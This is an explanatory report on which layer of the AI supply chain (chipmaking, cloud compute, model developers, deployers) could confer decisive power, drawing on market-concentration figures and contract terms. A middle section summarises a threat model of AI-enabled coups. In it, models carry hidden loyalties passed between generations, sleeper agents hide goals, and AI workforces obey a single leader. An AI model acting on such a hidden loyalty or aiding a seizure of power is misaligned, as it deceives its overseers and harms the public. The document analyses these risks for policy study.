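# Which Part of the AI Supply Chain Confers Power: Model Developers, Compute Providers or Deployers

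## What are the layers of AI production, and what makes one a chokepoint?

Advanced artificial intelligence comes from a long chain of industries, which researchers call the AI stack or the AI supply chain. Refiners supply the materials, a few engineering firms build the machines that print computer chips, and chip makers produce the processors. Cloud companies house the processors in data centres, developers train models there, and other companies and institutions use the models. Each layer needs the ones before it, and at some points only one firm can supply the next layer. Economists, political scientists and governments disagree about which layer would give its holder decisive power over everyone else. The answer determines whether an AI laboratory, a chip or cloud company, a platform or a government poses the greatest danger of concentrated power.

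### From the lithography machine to the user

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. Its customers include TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips are made in Taiwan. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory stacked beside the logic, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell. TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins memory and logic into a working part. Nvidia, an American chip designer, supplies roughly 86 per cent of AI accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI. It bundles them with CUDA, the industry-standard programming platform. Gambacorta and Shreeti,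 economists at the Bank for International Settlements, see the cost of switching away as one reason rivals such as AMD struggle to challenge Nvidia.

The processors then go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest of the cloud companies known as hyperscalers, together hold 63 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market. They rent out compute, meaning the processing capacity of the chips. They need electricity to expand, and in the United States a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

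Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek use compute to train models. Training starts from a network of numbers with little or no useful structure. Computers repeatedly run text, images or other data through the network, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. They are stored as a file that can be leaked or moved, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". The models with the highest general capability at a given time are called frontier models.

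Running a trained model, called inference, takes computation for every answer, so a developer still needs compute after training ends. A company that loses its supply of new chips can still run the models it has already trained, but one that loses its data centres cannot serve anyone until it finds others.

Deployers, at the top of the stack, put models to use or control the channel through which users reach them. Members of the public use models through applications such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or GitHub Copilot. A business may get the same model through its cloud provider or office software, and an army may get it in a system for sifting intelligence. Some companies occupy several layers. Google, for example, has its own cloud, models and consumer products.

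### When dependence becomes leverage

Leverage is the ability to change what another actor does by granting, denying or altering something it needs. A chokepoint is a layer or supplier that those who depend on it cannot replace in the time that matters. Chokepoints are rarer than big market shares. Fishman (2026) stresses this difference in *How to Fight an Economic War* to American officials who, in his view, reach for economic weapons they do not have. He defines a chokepoint by three conditions: a near-monopoly, no short-term substitutes, and the ability to inflict much more pain than one suffers. For AI, it helps to break these conditions into four tests: whether a close substitute exists, how long a replacement would take, whether the holder can act selectively, and whether it can survive retaliation.

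Medical masks show why the first two should be kept separate. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports, the shelves emptied and there was no substitute that month. Within a year, though, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, and China had lost whatever leverage it had. Leverage over rare earths, the metals used in high-strength magnets, can last longer because a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production. How much a delay matters also depends on the contest, since a two-year delay might annoy a hospital buying diagnostic software but ruin a developer racing its rivals.

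Selectivity means being able to hurt a chosen target while supply to everyone else continues. After war began in February 2026, Iran struck a few ships with cheap drones and missiles. Tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil held back from the Strait of Hormuz, while those carrying Iranian oil kept sailing. Before the war, analysts had assumed that Iran would not close the strait because its own oil leaves that way.

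Retaliation covers both the harm a holder does to itself and the harm its target can do in return. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that a 30 per cent disruption to America's supply of one such metal, neodymium, would cost the country more than $600 billion in output. By contrast, the United States could badly damage Canada with tariffs, but they would also raise its own fuel and car prices, and it exempted most Canadian goods. A target may also hold a chokepoint of its own. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell describes American officials coming to terms with China's control of rare earths, and argues that the United States must adjust to no longer being the only power with such weapons.

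### Four things a holder can do

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. Their paper *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) observes that global networks tend to grow lopsided. Newcomers join whichever bank, exchange or platform already has the most connections, because connecting there is most useful. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub also gains a means of coercion.

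The state can use the hub in two ways. It can limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or it can gather information from what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. A state may be able to do one but not the other, because the power to exclude particular users depends partly on law. With its allies, the United States could both extract data from SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers, and have banks cut off from it. It could also make internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be shut out of the internet.

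Farrell and Newman wrote about states. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the same condition for any "actor" able to exploit its position in a network. That definition includes companies, which own nearly all the hubs in AI.

The holder of an AI chokepoint might deny others access to what it supplies or observe how they use it. It might also direct their behaviour, by attaching conditions to supply or by changing how a model responds to everyone who relies on it. Finally, it might use the capability itself. This last possibility has no real counterpart in banking, where a messaging network is worth little to its owner except as a channel for others. A strong model, by contrast, can write software, do research or probe computer systems for whoever runs it.

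The layers differ widely in which of these uses they allow. ASML can withhold its machines, but making them does not let it use the models that its customers' customers train. A cloud company can cut off a customer and see how much compute that customer uses. A developer that also runs its own service can, at least in principle, do all four.

### How concentrated each layer is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Three firms with shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent give an index of 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. A monopolist gives 100 squared, or 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, about 2.4 in this example. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above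 1,800.

Akimitsu applied the index to the whole stack, with shares as of July 2026:

| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
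| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The shares come from public sources of uneven quality, and Akimitsu grades each one by how directly anyone has observed it. Where a source groups small firms together, the calculation omits their combined share. The index for packaging, for instance, is 8,100, the square of the leading firm's 90% share, but it would be 8,200 if a single rival held the other 10%. The figures are therefore lower bounds on concentration for the market as defined.

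The index depends heavily on how one defines the market, and the model figure is the least reliable in the table. It rests on one day's traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Akimitsu acknowledges that this is not a census, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that ChatGPT had 60 per cent of the chatbot market in 2024, which alone would put the index at 3,600 or more. If developers are grouped by country, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first part of 2026, as the United States and China pulled further ahead of other countries. The steep rise at the hardware end looks much more reliable, because no plausible market definition would add a second maker of EUV machines.

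Even an accurate index is relevant mainly to the first of the four tests. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives an index of 9,804. But gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium, so existing Western alumina refineries could recover it by adding equipment, without a new mine. Lithography has almost the same score but no comparable remedy. A high market share also does not amount to political power, which needs separate evidence.

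Akimitsu's most useful finding is that when an input makes up little of a product's cost, the threat from a chokepoint upstream is lost supply rather than higher prices. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price tripled, the chip would cost 0.2 per cent more, but if the gallium stopped arriving, the chip could not be made. A regulator watching for high prices would therefore miss the threat. Competition authorities have little power over these suppliers anyway, because the firms and refineries are mostly abroad. Governments therefore use export controls (legal limits on what may be supplied to foreigners) and subsidies for new capacity.

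### Who depends on whom

Market shares describe each layer separately. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records the links between organisations. Starting from 36 model providers, the team searched for deals, partnerships and investments in each month from November 2022 to October 2026 and collected more than 13,000 public documents. A language model extracted the relationships they described, including who supplied whom and with what. After cleaning, the network had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. When the team checked 50 random entries against their sources, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that it could no longer check.

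Google has the most links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ranking actors by how far upstream they sit instead puts TSMC at the top and American federal agencies and the US military near the bottom, among the buyers. Neither TSMC nor ASML is among the fifteen actors with the most links. A sole supplier with a few large customers can be indispensable even with few links, so counting links is better for identifying who could observe or steer many others than who could stop production.

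The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of the links between companies, and that inequality has grown since the end of 2023 even as more companies joined the network. Links involving compute and hardware are more concentrated than those involving models, which is consistent with Akimitsu's ordering. In hardware, Nvidia has 165 ties that cross from one cluster of companies to another, while second-placed AMD has 48. Among models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much closer together, with 213, 177 and 168 such ties.

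The map also contains loops. Microsoft invested in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX. MGX put money into OpenAI, which has promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. ASML, at the far upstream end, owns about 11 per cent of the French developer Mistral. It is hard to tell who has more power in arrangements like these from the direction of supply alone. The map is also incomplete, because Cen and colleagues could not see private contracts and searched only in English. They began from model providers, so the network is densest around those firms. Each link records a reported relationship, regardless of how much money or how many chips it involves.

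Neither study settles whether developers, compute providers or deployers hold decisive power. The case for developers is that whoever trains a strong enough model can use it for valuable work before others do and shape how it behaves for them. The case for compute providers is that nobody can train or run such a model at scale without chips and data centres that very few companies can supply. The case for deployers is that a model affects the world only through the products and institutions that adopt it, and whoever controls those can choose among models and decide what they are used for.

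## Would the company that trains the strongest model hold the most power?

The argument that the company with the strongest model would hold the most power has four premises. The company's model must be well ahead of everyone else's, and the company must be able to keep that advantage to itself. The model must also be good at things that help someone take power, such as breaking into computer systems, designing weapons or planning political strategy. Finally, rivals, employees and governments must all be unable to stop the company in time. A company that meets only some of these conditions might become very rich but still be unable to rule anyone.

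The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state illegally, even in an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and can control robots that do physical work. They consider heads of state and military officials as likely to attempt such a coup as the leaders of AI projects, so only part of their argument concerns developers.

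### Why a coup normally needs other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some of them with only a few battalions. On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority can win. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so each tries to join whoever looks likely to win. The plotters therefore capture a radio station, occupy important buildings and announce that the generals support them. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true, and people who dislike the coup keep quiet for their own safety. A plotter with a tenth of the army can succeed if the rest wait to see what happens.

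Even so, the plotters need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through the country, because it could not govern without cooperation. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. A government also needs civil servants to carry out its orders and workers to keep the economy running.

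AI that could do all of these jobs would remove this check. A leader with robot soldiers and AI officials would not have to persuade anyone. Strikes would have little effect, and the leader could later discard even the people who had helped him. Forethought identifies three things that would make such a coup more likely.

One is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. It has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Whoever commands the army benefits most, and the developer may not have planned any of this.

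Hidden loyalty, in which a model serves one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it, is more useful to a developer. A chief executive could replace engineers with AI that obeys him, then order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty to its successor, until one was designing or running military systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although Forethought concedes that in 2025 such deception was still crude and easy to discover. The plan would also fail if no army or ministry adopted the company's models.

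The case for developers depends mostly on the remaining risk factor, exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as computationally efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could run millions or even billions of copies around the clock. Its leaders could use them to hack an army's robots, plan a political takeover, or design and build weapons in secret. Hacking robots is decisive only against an army that has already replaced many of its soldiers with robots. A secret weapons programme does not depend on the opponent having automated its army, but it requires factories, materials and capable robots as well as a clever model.

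### Who gets to use the strongest models

The best evidence on exclusivity comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programme started with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

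So for a time, one company decided who could use an exceptionally strong hacking tool and who could protect themselves with it first. But its lead over other developers was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April, 16 days later, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Mythos Preview at 165 on Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability and GPT-5.5 at 162. Some scores on the index come from only a few tests, so a three-point difference may mean little. Open-weight models took much longer to come close. In late October the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, still below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than six months earlier.

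In June Anthropic began to release its strongest model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In Fable, the public version, safeguards pass questions on certain dangerous topics to an older, weaker model. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. The November upgrades kept this division. By then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

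This arrangement makes the exclusivity premise more plausible than it would seem from a list of publicly available models. Anyone can pay for the model's general intelligence, but Anthropic chooses who gets its full ability in hacking and biology, and hacking is one of the abilities that matter most in Forethought's scenarios. There is a good safety reason for the restriction, and Forethought expects companies to withhold such abilities for that reason. It recommends sharing them with several independent groups so that no small circle has them alone. Project Glasswing partly does this, but Anthropic chooses who takes part.

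Companies also use their models internally before releasing them. In 2025, Forethought put the usual delay at months and pointed out that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. A developer's lead over the public is therefore longer than any comparison of released models implies. Its rivals also have unreleased models, so the delay is much weaker evidence of one developer's lead over another.

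### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models limit how long a capability can stay exclusive. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can neither monitor the model's use nor withdraw it. Researchers usually measure the lag between open and closed models by taking an open model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI has its own index, which combines many tests into one scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people.

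The most careful comparison of open and closed models at hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, some solvable by a technically minded novice and others requiring an expert. It also had them attack simulated networks. One attack took 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks, but on the networks it got only as far as one from November 2025.

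*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Ability | Source | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days (31 points) |
| General, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (8 points) |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
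| Hacking, October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | 6 to 7 months (11 points) |
| Various, public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Various, private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The scores use different scales, so only the time lags are comparable. The lag is probably longer on private questions because developers cannot train on them or tune their models to them. If so, public tests make open models look closer than they are.

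The lag also shrinks when a strong open model appears, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Estimates can go out of date within months. In April the US government's testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the American leaders. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that by July Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

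Near-parity in general ability did not extend to hacking. British and American government testers jointly found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models, though better than GLM-5.2, according to Aspen Digital. AISI also warned that its own figure might not hold, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen and open models had not yet shown they could match them.

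A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Intruders do not need the newest model to break into ordinary software, so its owner has no monopoly on such attacks. But the tests reveal little about hardened military systems. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and nobody has publicly tested how much an extra six months of progress would help against an army's own security staff.

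### Rivals, thieves, employees and the state

The most obvious objection is that competitors catch up. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's general index with 169, and Google had 166. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, but eight days after its release Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Interconnects noted that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources.

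Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall because training costs are rising, a government might merge the companies' work into one national project, and the first company to automate its own research could pull away from the others. The leading group had not shrunk by October 2026, when the three companies that Forethought named as leaders in April 2025 were still the top three.

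Forethought's better reply is that several equal leaders can still be dangerous, since each may have abilities that courts, legislatures and ordinary citizens lack. A rival can check another company only if it finds out what that company is doing and has a reason to intervene. Rivals would help most against hidden loyalties, which Forethought fears auditors will miss because their own AI is weaker than the developer's. Auditors could instead use a rival's equally strong model, provided the developer gave them enough access to its own model and training data.

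Another objection is that a spy or a disgruntled employee could steal the weights. Theft would end the developer's exclusive control of the model, but it might not make anyone safer. The thief would need data centres to run the model at scale, and a foreign intelligence service would have no particular reason to protect another country's constitution. Precautions against theft also have a drawback, because a company that fears spies has a good reason to give fewer of its own staff access to the model. Forethought expects executives to use this argument when they ask for access that their staff do not have.

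Staff are a more serious obstacle, at least for now. They work with new models before the public does, often in versions with few safeguards, and they can refuse an order or go to a journalist. Forethought accepts this but argues that the check will disappear as AI takes over the research. A small experiment by Epoch suggests that AI was not yet able to do so in October 2026. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that no model could reliably meet the organisation's standards, and that the models were weakest at open-ended work such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Epoch is not an AI laboratory, and the laboratories have better models than those it tested. Still, experimental design is a large part of AI research, so an executive who wanted to plant a hidden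 loyalty in 2026 would probably have had to recruit some of his researchers or deceive them.

Finally, developers depend on others to operate. Many rent their compute from cloud companies that could cut them off, and all are subject to some state's law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, though Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and considered the flaws it exposed minor, but it disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.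 It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This is strong evidence against the premise that nobody can stop a developer in time. A single letter took one of the world's most capable models off the market in a day, and the company complied while disagreeing. But the order restricted who could have access, and its terms did not prevent Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally. The government was also reacting to a public product that it could examine, whereas people plotting a coup would avoid giving it anything to react to. And if the plotters were in the government, its power over the company would help them.

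### How much of a lead would be enough

Forethought sets no threshold, but says that once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could amount to an enormous gap in capability. Mozilla's estimates show how this could become true, though it isn't yet. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. That advantage is worth paying for, but it would not let a company overpower a state. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks 2^4.4, or about 21, times as long.

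Epoch's index gives a similar impression of the present. The average gap between closed and open models is 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). GPT-5.5 is clearly better, but it is hard to see how its owner could have used that advantage to defeat a government that had GPT-5, an army and the power to switch off the data centres.

How long the lead must last depends on the plan. Hacking an automated army might take only days, so a lead of a few weeks could be enough. But the developer would need a large lead in hacking, and the army would first have to replace its soldiers with machines. Building a secret force would take months of manufacturing even if the design work were almost instant. Wearing down courts and legislatures from within usually takes years, as it did in Venezuela, Davidson's main example, so a developer would have to stay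 ahead through many generations of models. Judging by public scores, no developer in 2026 kept a clear lead over its closest rivals for more than a few weeks at a time.

Such a lead gives a company considerable influence, including a say in who can fix their software before attackers exploit it. The company would need a much larger lead to rule, most likely from research that sped up dramatically inside it without other companies knowing. The relevant measure is the gap between a developer's best internal model and the best model available to anyone who might oppose it, and no public index tracks that gap.

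## Can chip makers and cloud companies turn control of compute into control of AI?

Many developers rent their compute, so its suppliers might seem able to dictate to them. The idea that compute is a good point of control comes from research on regulation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can regulate compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, because it has four useful properties.

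Compute is detectable, since training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large building that needs a lot of power and cooling. It is also excludable, because whoever has a chip can unplug it or block a user's access, whereas anyone who has downloaded a published algorithm can easily copy it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Very few companies supply the best chips. Compute is also quantifiable, because a chip performs a known number of operations a second.

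A US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. A cloud company would notice a run that large from its own billing records, without reading any of the customer's data. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and a training run might achieve 30 per cent of that. The run would therefore need 10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 990 × 10^12), or about 3.4 × 10^11, chip-seconds, which is 94 million chip-hours. A customer with 50,000 chips would take 78 days.

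Small uses of AI are much harder to control through compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with one chip and $200. A compute owner can therefore hope to control the training of frontier models and their sale to millions of people, but not everything that people do with AI.

### What a state can do that a supplier cannot

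A state can use all four properties together because its laws bind every company in its territory. It can make all cloud companies report their largest customers and order them all to refuse a particular customer. Export controls on chips extend this power abroad. A single cloud company sees only its own customers, and a developer it turns away can try another provider. To match a state, the big cloud companies would have to agree to refuse the same customer, and competition authorities would probably act against them for it.

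Market dominance and physical control of chips also belong to different companies. Nvidia dominates its market but gives up physical control of its chips when it sells them. Amazon can unplug the chips in its data centres, but it has several large competitors.

Cloud companies also lose revenue when they refuse customers, which discourages them from using their control of compute to control AI. Sastry and colleagues advise against letting them decide who may have compute, because the companies profit from selling it and would approve too many customers. That is a worry for regulators but some reassurance to anyone who fears that cloud companies will cut off customers for political reasons. In 2024 the same researchers saw no sign that compute providers were using their position for political or ideological ends, though they thought this could change.

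### What Nvidia can grant or refuse

When Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, it decides whose order to fill first. A cloud company that gets its chips six months early can sign up a developer before its rivals have anything to offer. But Nvidia's leverage covers only future deliveries, so a developer can keep using the chips its cloud company already has.

Nvidia could keep control of its chips for longer if they needed permission to run. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that carries a digital licence and stops or slows down when the licence expires. They discuss it as a tool for regulators, but note that chip makers could also use it to enforce their own terms of service. They call such mechanisms highly speculative and warn that an attacker who gained control of one could disable computers on a large scale.

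Chip makers can also use money to gain influence over AI. Neoclouds are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, mostly from buildings they do not own. According to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, Nvidia and Google guarantee rent for some neoclouds. A guarantor can help decide which neoclouds grow, and Nvidia has a reason to want more of them because the largest cloud companies design chips that compete with its own. Nvidia also supports developers. The Information's *Nvidia $100B OpenAI Credit Support* (2026) put its backing for OpenAI at $100 billion. Guarantees like these give Nvidia influence, but it may have to pay if a company it backs fails.

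Cloud companies can own shares in a developer without gaining much control over it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, its "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting stock. A company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board.

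Large customers also have substitutes for Nvidia's chips. UncoverAlpha describes a cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic with more than 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips, which is being expanded to a million. Microsoft was negotiating with TSMC for capacity to make more than 300,000 of its next Maia chips. Such chips weaken Nvidia's position, but companies that design their own can still depend on TSMC to make them, as Microsoft's negotiations show.

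### What a cloud company can do to its tenant

A cloud company can suspend a customer, deliver capacity late, charge more or watch what the customer does. Suspension is the most drastic of these and the easiest to target, because the company can block one account without affecting the others. It is also the most likely to lead to a lawsuit and to frighten other customers.

Deliberate delay is harder to prove, because a supplier could blame shortages of power or equipment. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers have AI products of their own and could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Sightline Climate expected power constraints and equipment shortages to delay 30 to 50 per cent of data-centre projects in 2026, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages*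 (2026).

Forlini reports Anthropic's concern that suppliers may also learn about its operations and its need for compute, then use that knowledge to compete with it. A cloud company can readily see how many chips a customer uses, which kind, for how long and how they are connected. It might then guess when a customer that is also a rival is preparing a large new model. It would have to inspect the customer's work to find out what the model can do, and customers demand assurances that it won't.

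These instruments all put pressure on the developer. To change how a model behaves, a cloud company would have to use them to make the developer change it, so the cloud company's influence depends a good deal on how much protection the developer has in its contracts.

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story from September 2026, gives the terms of Anthropic's agreements with six suppliers:

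| Supplier | Planned spending | Main reported term |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases; neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| Google | $111.1 billion, to 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses too little |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | up to $84.5 billion, to 2029 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
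| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to 2033 | Anthropic cannot cancel unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| AMD | over $20 billion | AMD also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock |

About 80 per cent of the total is non-cancellable or must be paid even if Anthropic doesn't use the compute. The terms are much clearer about what Anthropic owes if it uses too little than about what a supplier owes if it delivers too little. Anthropic warns investors that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

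The total of Anthropic's compute commitments depends on what is counted. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, based on the public version of the prospectus a month later. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gets as much as $750 billion by including chip leases. OpenAI expected in August to spend a similar amount, about $750 billion, on compute by 2030 and wanted 30 gigawatts of capacity by then, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛*.

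Anthropic has spread its work across several clouds and four kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. The software that sends each job to a suitable chip and cloud took years of significant investment to build, according to Forlini. Few customers could do the same. Narechania, in *The AI Technology Stack*, calls switching between clouds difficult and costly because their systems work together poorly. But 龙 reports that Amazon and Google account for 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts Anthropic signed up for between October 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic could probably work around the loss of one of its smaller suppliers, but not the sudden loss of Amazon or Google.

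### The labs can pay more

Dylan Patel made the opposing case in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* in August 2026. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries. He expects the leading labs to get most of the world's compute because they can make more money from it than anyone else.

A megawatt of compute costs about $10 million to $15 million a year, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company serving a free open-weight model can also cover its costs at that price but cannot afford several times as much, so the labs outbid it. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30 per cent of the compute added in 2026, and that contracts already signed will give them 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so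 half of the new electricity provides much more than half of the new computing capacity. He thinks the two companies will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028 if the trend continues.

Patel's figure of 30 per cent for 2026 may be a little high. He expects the two labs to grow from just under 4 gigawatts combined to more than 10, in a year when the world adds about 30 gigawatts. That growth would be at least 20 per cent of the new capacity, and the labs would have to reach about 13 gigawatts for it to be 30 per cent. But his general point has held up well. In March he thought Anthropic would find it very hard to get well above 5 gigawatts by the end of the year, and by August he expected it to pass 5.

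Part of the reason is that Anthropic paid more. SpaceX had built data centres before finding customers for them, and Patel says it could charge Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million a megawatt, enough to recover its investment in about a year. Most clouds have to agree a price earlier, because lenders won't finance construction until a customer has committed.

Suppliers' ability to raise prices weakens the argument that the labs will end up on top. Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt to take 70 or 80 per cent of new compute in 2028, and he doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much. Nvidia and the memory makers would raise their prices as well. The labs could use the compute, but their suppliers would take a large share of the money. The labs might also earn less than Patel expects if governments stop them from releasing their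 best models.

Patel counts compute as a lab's when the lab uses it, even if another company owns and runs it. A lab can get more capacity by outbidding other customers, but the owner can still switch that capacity off.

### What a threat would cost each side

Economists call it a hold-up when one side comes to depend on a deal and the other uses that dependence to demand better terms. Suppose a lab rents 1,000 megawatts from one host at $12 million per megawatt a year, and each megawatt brings in $50 million of revenue a year. The lab pays the host $12 billion a year and takes in $50 billion, which leaves $38 billion before its other costs.

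If the host cuts the lab off and the lab needs a year to find a replacement, the lab loses the whole $38 billion. The host can find another tenant in three months, so it loses a quarter of a year's rent, or $3 billion. Staying together would therefore save them $41 billion. If they bargained and split that evenly, the host would get $20.5 billion on top of the $9 billion it could have earned from another tenant, and the rent would rise from $12 million to $29.5 million a megawatt.

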